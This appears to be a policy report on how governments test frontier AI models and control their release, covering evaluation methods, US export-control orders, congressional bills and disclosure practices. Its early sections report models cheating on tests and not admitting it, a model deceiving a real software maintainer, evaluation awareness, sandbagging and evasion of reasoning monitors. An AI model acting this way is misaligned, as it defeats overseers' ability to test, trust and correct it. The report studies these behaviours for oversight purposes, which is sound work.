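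Asking a model about its conduct is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI instead uses a second AI model to search the records and has people review them. NIST says CAISI has also built a tool to search its past test records for cheating. These checks can fail too. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating attempts.

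#### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that detects signs of a test may follow rules it would break elsewhere. The model could also fail a dangerous task on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The combination is worrying because written reasoning is one of the main places testers look for evaluation awareness. OpenAI had already acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited what its tests of GPT-6 Astra could show about how the model would behave in other settings.

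Models can find many clues about where they are. In an experiment that UK AISI reported in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. It also pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite measures meant to prevent this.

Such behaviour can be hard to interpret. In the July incident, UK AISI could not tell when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the model thought the software maintainer was fictional, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. But the maintainer was real, and a model can do serious harm if it mistakes the real world for a test.

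Testers can look for written remarks by the model about being tested, and can check whether its behaviour changes when they make a scenario more realistic. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour with a simulation based on internal use of Codex, its coding agent. UK AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a 2025 study. A sudden improvement after a small amount of extra training can also be a sign of sandbagging, because it suggests the model already had the skill.

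Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a genuine success at a difficult task. GPT-6.2 Astra may have detected that Zero Energy was a test, but it still had to find a way through the network. Testers should be more cautious about failures and good behaviour, because a model could fake either during a test.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a perfectly designed test can miss a rare success. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is:

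(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with a run of failures at 95% confidence, testers set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model that fails all 10 attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26%, or about one in four. If it fails all 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to 3%.

An attacker may care less about a model's success rate than about whether any attempt works. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A tester who made only 10 attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and could then report that the model had failed at a task where an attacker making 100 attempts would probably succeed.

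The same method gives a lower limit on the true success rate, even when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, so its lower limit is only 9%.

Real attacks are rarely independent. Repeated attempts on one company may alert its defenders, and a model that lacks some necessary knowledge may fail every time for the same reason. Attempts on 100 different companies would be closer to independent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which government testers and many criminal groups could afford.

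### Whether 30 days is enough

UK AISI's experience suggests that the 30 days in the US order are long enough to run existing tests. The institute completed its 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. At about 15 hours each, the runs would have taken more than a week one after another, so it must have run several at once. Model use for all 12 runs cost only about $2,000.

Preparing tests can take longer than a review. The Zero Energy simulation took five months to build, so if officials find during a review that they need a new one of that size, it won't be ready in time. They have to build tests between reviews and keep enough in reserve, since the best models may beat a new test the first time it is used.

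Unexpected results also take time to understand. In July 2026, UK AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the security alert and had a basic account of events within days. It published its investigation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did on 23 October, 12 weeks after the incident. If a similar surprise came on day 20 of an American review, officials would have ten days left to investigate it.

The institute has warned that pressure to keep up with faster releases may stop outside testers from doing the checks needed for a reliable result. Cheating adds to the work because someone has to check whether each apparent success was real. A team could save time by reading fewer records, but it would then be more likely to report a false result.

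The number of staff matters as much as the number of days. CAISI completed about two evaluations a month between its first agreements with developers and May 2026, with less than a third of UK AISI's staff. Reviews can easily overlap, since OpenAI alone prepared GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 for release between June and November 2026. If the same specialists have to test two or three models at once, each model gets much less than 30 days of their attention during a 30-day review.

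Developers can save some of that time by arranging secure access, technical support and a stable checkpoint before the testing period begins. If the developer agreed, testing could also continue while only trusted partners have the model, which would give evaluators more time to run human trials and investigate puzzling results.

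## Deciding on release: legal power, reasons and appeal

When testing finds something alarming, a government can advise the developer, ask it to wait, use its power as a customer, or forbid the release. UK AISI can only advise. In June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Officials need no legal power to advise a developer or make a request. They don't have to cite a statute or write down their reasons, and the developer has no formal decision to challenge. This makes requests quick, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer agreed with the officials or gave in to them.

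As a customer, a government can refuse to buy from a developer or put conditions in its contracts. The law firm HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would let the US government use any AI it buys however it chooses. The Pentagon went further when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although that dispute was about military uses, not a test result. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the same firm's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Purchasing power is a poor way to protect the public from a dangerous model, because the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

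Officials need a law to forbid a release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that President Trump could not have created a mandatory permit by executive order alone, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. Congress has passed no law on releasing AI models, so officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn had to find an older law that might apply.

### What export-control law covers

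They chose the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and intangible technology as well as physical goods.

BIS can require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS had earlier sent such letters to Nvidia about sales to China. Rozenshtein calls the June letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

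According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal provisions. One of them, section 744.22 of the regulations, deals with military-intelligence use by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That section fits the order badly because the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

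The second provision, in the 2018 Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. A model with exceptional hacking skills could plausibly qualify. But interim controls apply only to exports, so the government would also have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the servers. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on which part of this exchange counts as the export.

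The weights are the simplest case, because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly with controlled weights could count as exporting them to the engineer's home country. But a control on weights would affect only such employees, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein adds that the control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

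The government could argue instead that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a user in another country working instructions for building such a tool, the answer might be an export. This theory avoids the problem of the weights, since the user does receive the answer. However, most customers were asking about things unrelated to controlled items, and Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help to build.

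The order cut off access to the running model. The deemed-export rule applies to a foreigner inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 customer sees neither the weights nor the source code, so Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a prompt and its answer a release.

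The government's best reply is that access alone would gradually transfer some of the technology, because a rival laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release. Programmers write source code, and computers run a converted version called object code. A skilled person can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The analogy is good but not perfect, because a laboratory that distils a model can obtain much of its ability without reconstructing its code.

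In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law fell short. This is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers, and the Senate has not passed this one.

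Anthropic might also have relied on an exception in the regulations for software that is already widely disseminated. But that defence would conflict with its best argument, which is that customers send prompts and never receive the software. If that is right, Anthropic has hardly disseminated the software.

#### Other laws the government might have used

BIS could have put advanced models on its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration created a category for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

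The Treasury has broader powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, using IEEPA would have had an even weaker legal basis than using export controls.

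### The case for the order

Several lawyers find the government's position stronger than this analysis suggests. Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, called the government's case persuasive. Loveless argued that export controls exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, and that frontier models are such a technology. If officials believe that a flaw could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course, on this view, is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

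This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't show whether the law allowed the action. Loveless assumes that foreign access is a deemed export and doesn't explain how an answer from a hosted model releases the underlying technology.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the procedure in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, and that CAISI does such assessments for the Commerce Department.

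That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the underlying model very dangerous and the safeguards very good. The government has not published an assessment that would show whether CAISI held both views.

### Free speech and fair procedure

Critics have raised two constitutional concerns. The first is about speech, because the government could use its control over a model's release to influence the text it produces. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that they did so with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, where the reported concerns were about hacking.

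A retaliation claim would probably have been stronger in June, given the Pentagon's open hostility to Anthropic. But a court would also have had to consider that Amazon had reported a real flaw to the government.

The second concern is procedure. Anthropic received verbal evidence, a 90-minute deadline and a letter without reasons. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all of them.

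The 2018 Act makes such letters hard to challenge. It exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires public comment on new federal rules and lets people ask a court to overturn an unreasonable agency decision. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it will find it harder to win by showing that officials weighed the evidence badly.

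### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 while they were building it into the company's products. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime.

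Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that the models' output counts as informational material.

The court never decided any of this because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

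The next company may face the same difficulty. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and a lawsuit over a new legal question usually takes much longer. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggested that other businesses might also get faster and better results by negotiating. If they follow this advice, BIS can keep using a doubtful power because no case will last long enough for a court to rule on it.

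### Whether requests amount to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the order turned a voluntary review into a licensing system. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request to limit GPT-5.6 carried an implied threat. The group accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects to one president holding this power in secret. Officials could, for example, approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know.

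The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion even though it opposes formal licensing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and compares it unfavourably with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Londoño considers the FDA's process too heavy for AI, but the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that sets out its powers. An AI regulator created by Congress would likewise have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. In June 2026 developers faced much of the uncertainty of licensing without those protections.

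The administration replies that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing and that developers choose when to release. Kessler weakened this reply in his July testimony by saying something a developer could reasonably take as a warning. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler answered that developers now knew of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker ignored the order's pathway.

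Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so Londoño goes too far in saying the case showed that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation. The case shows that a company can cooperate and still lose its product after release, which is a worse problem for anyone planning a launch.

Just Security adds that large developers may not mind the informality. A company with good access to the White House can gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than from a public law that treats it and its competitors equally. Smaller companies have less influence and fewer ways to find out what officials want.

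#### The argument for discretion

Officials can reasonably say that new models create dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. A statute written in 2024 would probably not have described what Mythos could do, and requiring a long hearing before officials act could leave a dangerous model in use for weeks. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The informal approach also ended both June disputes within three weeks.

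The need for speed justifies acting before the reasons are complete, but it doesn't explain why officials never published them. The government could have stopped Fable 5 on Friday and given Anthropic a written explanation on Monday. Emergency powers in other fields often work this way, with a short order first and a fuller decision later. Several proposals for AI follow the same pattern.

### The proposals in Congress

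Congress had passed none of the main bills by 5 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would both let the government block models and override state AI laws.

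| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders last up to 45 or 90 days | In House committees since 23 July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Government approval for advanced models | Before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
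| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards; the Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests before internal or external use | Discussion draft |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Government, with outside testers | Risk assessments and tests | Before risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outline for legislation |

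The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors from both parties. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

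The July text gives the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, after a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both steps if the danger was too imminent to allow them. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

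Every order would have to state its basis, the restrictions it imposed and the conditions for lifting them. The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user. An "imminent" risk is one that is present or impending.

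This standard is much clearer than "national security", though "impending" is open to interpretation. Under the July text, federal officials can also restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. They could try to avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals.

#### MONITOR, SAFE and the AI Kill Switch Act

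The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A developer would know which regulator to ask, whereas in June 2026 several offices seemed to have a say. But harmless models would need approval too, and a slow regulator could delay a release by not deciding.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three in their view, and the only one with formal backing from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Act's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a model can do damage inside a laboratory before anyone considers releasing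 it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the full system of standards and tests meant to inform that decision.

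Hashim and colleagues don't discuss what written reasons or appeals MONITOR and SAFE would provide. If a bill doesn't address these, developers can usually challenge a final agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which would give them more protection than Anthropic had. That protection may be of little use unless the court acts quickly, because a model can become outdated during a year of litigation.

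The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a guaranteed ability to shut down certain AI systems. Lieu's office cites the Fable 5 case, saying the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But Anthropic switched off both models within about five hours of receiving the letter. The case lacked an agreed rule for when the government could demand a shutdown, and a technical shutdown requirement would not supply one.

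#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give the government more power over his own company. Before the June order, he argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

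A power over training would apply earlier than the other powers in this section. Officials would have to judge an unfinished model from tests of earlier versions and the company's plans. This evidence would be weaker than in a review before release, so written reasons and an appeal would be more important.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor can't, and the heads of other leading laboratories had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

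But it is a weak argument for keeping the present system, which large developers helped to design in private. Critics cannot check whether a secret framework protects small companies. A public law can limit its heaviest duties to the largest companies. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, requires continuous independent assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

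#### A narrower emergency power

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that BIS be allowed to enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The relevant congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

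Separating the tester from the enforcer would make it harder for officials to act before looking for evidence. It could also make developers less willing to share problems with CAISI, since anything they disclosed might lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council recognises this danger and says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

Its standard for emergency action may be too strict, because it requires a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". No one had publicly shown that Fable 5 was causing such harm on 12 June. Read literally, the test would have prevented the government from acting until attackers had used the flaw, when a restriction might have been too late. The FRONTIER Act's test of "present or impending" risk deals with this problem better.

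### Replaying 12 June 2026

#### Under the FRONTIER Act

If the July text of the FRONTIER Act had been law and Fable 5 had met the Act's definition of a frontier model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision and could have acted on the same Friday.

| Question | What happened | Under the July text |
|---|---|---|
| What warning did Anthropic get? | Disputed calls, then 90 minutes | Notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless the risk was too imminent |
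| What did the order restrict? | Access by foreigners, which shut out everyone | Deployment or use of the model, in whole or in part |
| What reasons did it give? | None for why the restrictions were necessary | Its basis and the conditions for lifting it |
| How long could it last? | No announced limit | Until 27 July, unless Lutnick issued a final order |
| How could Anthropic contest it? | Private talks, or an uncertain lawsuit | A fast hearing, then the federal court in Washington |

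The time limit would not have changed the outcome, because the government lifted the controls on 30 June, before the limit would have expired. A provisional order followed by a final one could have kept Fable 5 offline for 135 days before Lutnick needed a new finding. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would not have expired before 30 June either.

A narrower scope could have made more difference. Lutnick could have restricted only the model's cyber functions, without having to sort users by nationality, and Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on a fix. He would also have had to write down any condition about strengthening the government's own systems, which one official gave as a reason only later.

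At the hearing, Lutnick would have had to show that Amazon's finding created an impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards would have helped Anthropic. Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results might have helped less than the company expected, because the bill excludes risks from information available elsewhere in a similar form only if the other source isn't itself a foundation model. Anthropic could still have argued that help from GPT-5.5 was "publicly available", and the hearing officer would have had to decide how the two provisions fit together.

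The bill might have done little for Legion. Its summary gives the developer the right to a hearing but does not mention customers, so a company that depended on Fable 5 might have had to rely on Anthropic to defend its access.

#### Under the MONITOR Act

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have made its main decision before Fable 5 launched on 9 June. Government and private testers had found no universal jailbreak by then, so the regulator might well have approved the model. Or it could have delayed the launch to examine the underlying model's hacking abilities, which already worried some officials.

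Amazon's chief executive raised the flaw with officials on 11 June, two days after the launch. If the regulator had approved Fable 5, it would have had to decide whether the new evidence justified withdrawing approval. A licence would have given both sides a record of what the testers had examined and how much risk the government had accepted, so they could have argued about whether Amazon's finding changed that risk. But the regulator would still have needed an emergency procedure, because no test before release can find every flaw that millions of users might discover afterwards.

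## What to publish and what to keep secret

A written order like the one the FRONTIER Act would require has to describe the danger that prompted it, and some descriptions would help an attacker. Officials therefore need a way to tell which parts of a review would be harmful to publish.

### Four good reasons for secrecy

When a test uncovers a flaw in a real program, the technical details are dangerous until the program's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. Security researchers usually give the maker a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix. In 2025 it began a trial of naming the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without saying what the flaw is.

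Naming a product with an unpatched flaw is riskier now that anyone with a capable model can use it to search for the flaw. A government could publish the number of unpatched flaws and withhold the product names until fixes are released.

The second reason for secrecy is to protect test material. A set of test tasks becomes much less useful once developers can train a model on it. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This justifies withholding the tasks, the answers and any record of a test run that would reveal them, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything else. Exam boards, for example, publish the syllabus and the results without releasing next year's paper.

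Third, some findings contain instructions for causing harm. Those that concern biological weapons may have to stay secret permanently, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. But testers can often report how serious a problem is without explaining how to exploit it. Without printing a jailbreak, the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* disclosed that the time testers needed to find a universal one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

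Officials could reasonably delay publishing even the headline finding for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Announcing that such a model gives good advice on making a pathogen would direct people to it, and nobody could withdraw the model.

The last reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets, such as a model's weights, its training methods and the developer's customer list. The developer owns these and can agree to release them, so officials should at least ask before withholding them.

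| Reason for secrecy | Rules | Participants | Findings | Reasons for a decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws | Nothing | The maker of the affected software, until the fix | Technical details, until the fix | Details that would identify the flaw | Nothing |
| Test material | Tasks, answers and perhaps the pass mark | Nothing | Records of test runs | Any tasks they quote | Nothing |
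| Harmful instructions | Nothing | Nothing | Methods and transcripts, sometimes for good | The instructions themselves | Nothing |
| Trade secrets | Nothing | Customer lists | How the developer built the model | Any company secrets they quote | Nothing |

The last column is empty because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a developer can appeal, even though the appeal itself might need a closed hearing. Most other rules wouldn't help an attacker either. Except for the test material, secrecy mainly hurts the companies that have to follow the rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out in August 2026 that companies left out of the White House briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

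Export controls offer a precedent for publishing rules on sensitive technology. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths and hardware performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would let officials classify specific technical findings from an AI review, but not the review's existence, length or outcome.

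### Britain publishes selected results

UK AISI comes closest to this among the governments that test models themselves. In 2024 it said it chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power behind them and how widely available they would be. It aimed to publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would never label a system "safe", which makes it harder for a developer to advertise a published result as a seal of approval.

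The AI Security Institute names models and reports unwelcome facts about them. For example, it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even some of the institute's advice to ministers becomes public. A letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November, appeared on the government's website the next day.

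More detailed findings go to a smaller audience. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and other governments among the recipients.

The weakness of the British practice is that the institute decides case by case what to publish. If it tests a model and says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something too dangerous to mention, or wanted to spare the developer embarrassment. The third possibility matters because the institute relies on developers' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House's request to developers is a more likely reason than anything the British published. Still, because the institute can lose access this easily,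 it has a motive to be lenient with developers.

It would help if the institute published a list of every evaluation it completes, with a short reason for each result it withholds. The institute could add each entry after the model's release, so the list would not reveal a developer's launch plans.

### The EU collects more than it publishes

The EU relies mainly on reports from developers. Its AI Act sets their duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A developer with good reason for delay can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

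A Model Report must describe the model, the risks the developer assessed, the test results and the safeguards. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it normally includes the reports of any outside evaluators. This is close to what a reader would want to know about a release decision, though the reasons are the developer's, not the government's.

Most of the information developers give the AI Office stays there, and its staff must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. The code commits developers to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must outline the results and safeguards, but the developer can remove anything that would weaken its protections or expose sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model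 that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary and how much to cut. Two companies with equally risky models could therefore publish very different amounts. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act but hasn't promised to publish summaries.

The EU is much more open about its rules and participants. Anyone can read the AI Act and the code of practice, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission restricts a model, EU law requires it to give reasons, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

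### California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish and justify any significant change to it within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played.

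The law's rule on redactions is its best part for this purpose. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

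Californian officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

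New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports.

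Both states depend on developers to describe their own products accurately. A company that tests its models poorly, or doesn't look for a danger, can honestly report nothing alarming.

### China publishes the list of approved services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a register of services that have completed the process, listing each service's name, company, filing number and date. The register had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

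Under a technical document from February 2024, which formed the basis of a later national standard, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. Many of the risks concern political content, so passing is little evidence of whether a model can break into computer networks.

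China's register lists only successes, and the authorities don't publish test results or refusals. Even applicants may learn little about why they failed. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of one AI company who said the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and had to ask its peers what to change. A government can therefore publish its rules and a list of participants, as China does, without making clear how it decides.

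### What the US government still publishes

CAISI published some of its model evaluations before June 2026. The Wall Street Journal then reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, criticized the pause. In a letter released on 30 June and quoted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings help American researchers build on one another's work.

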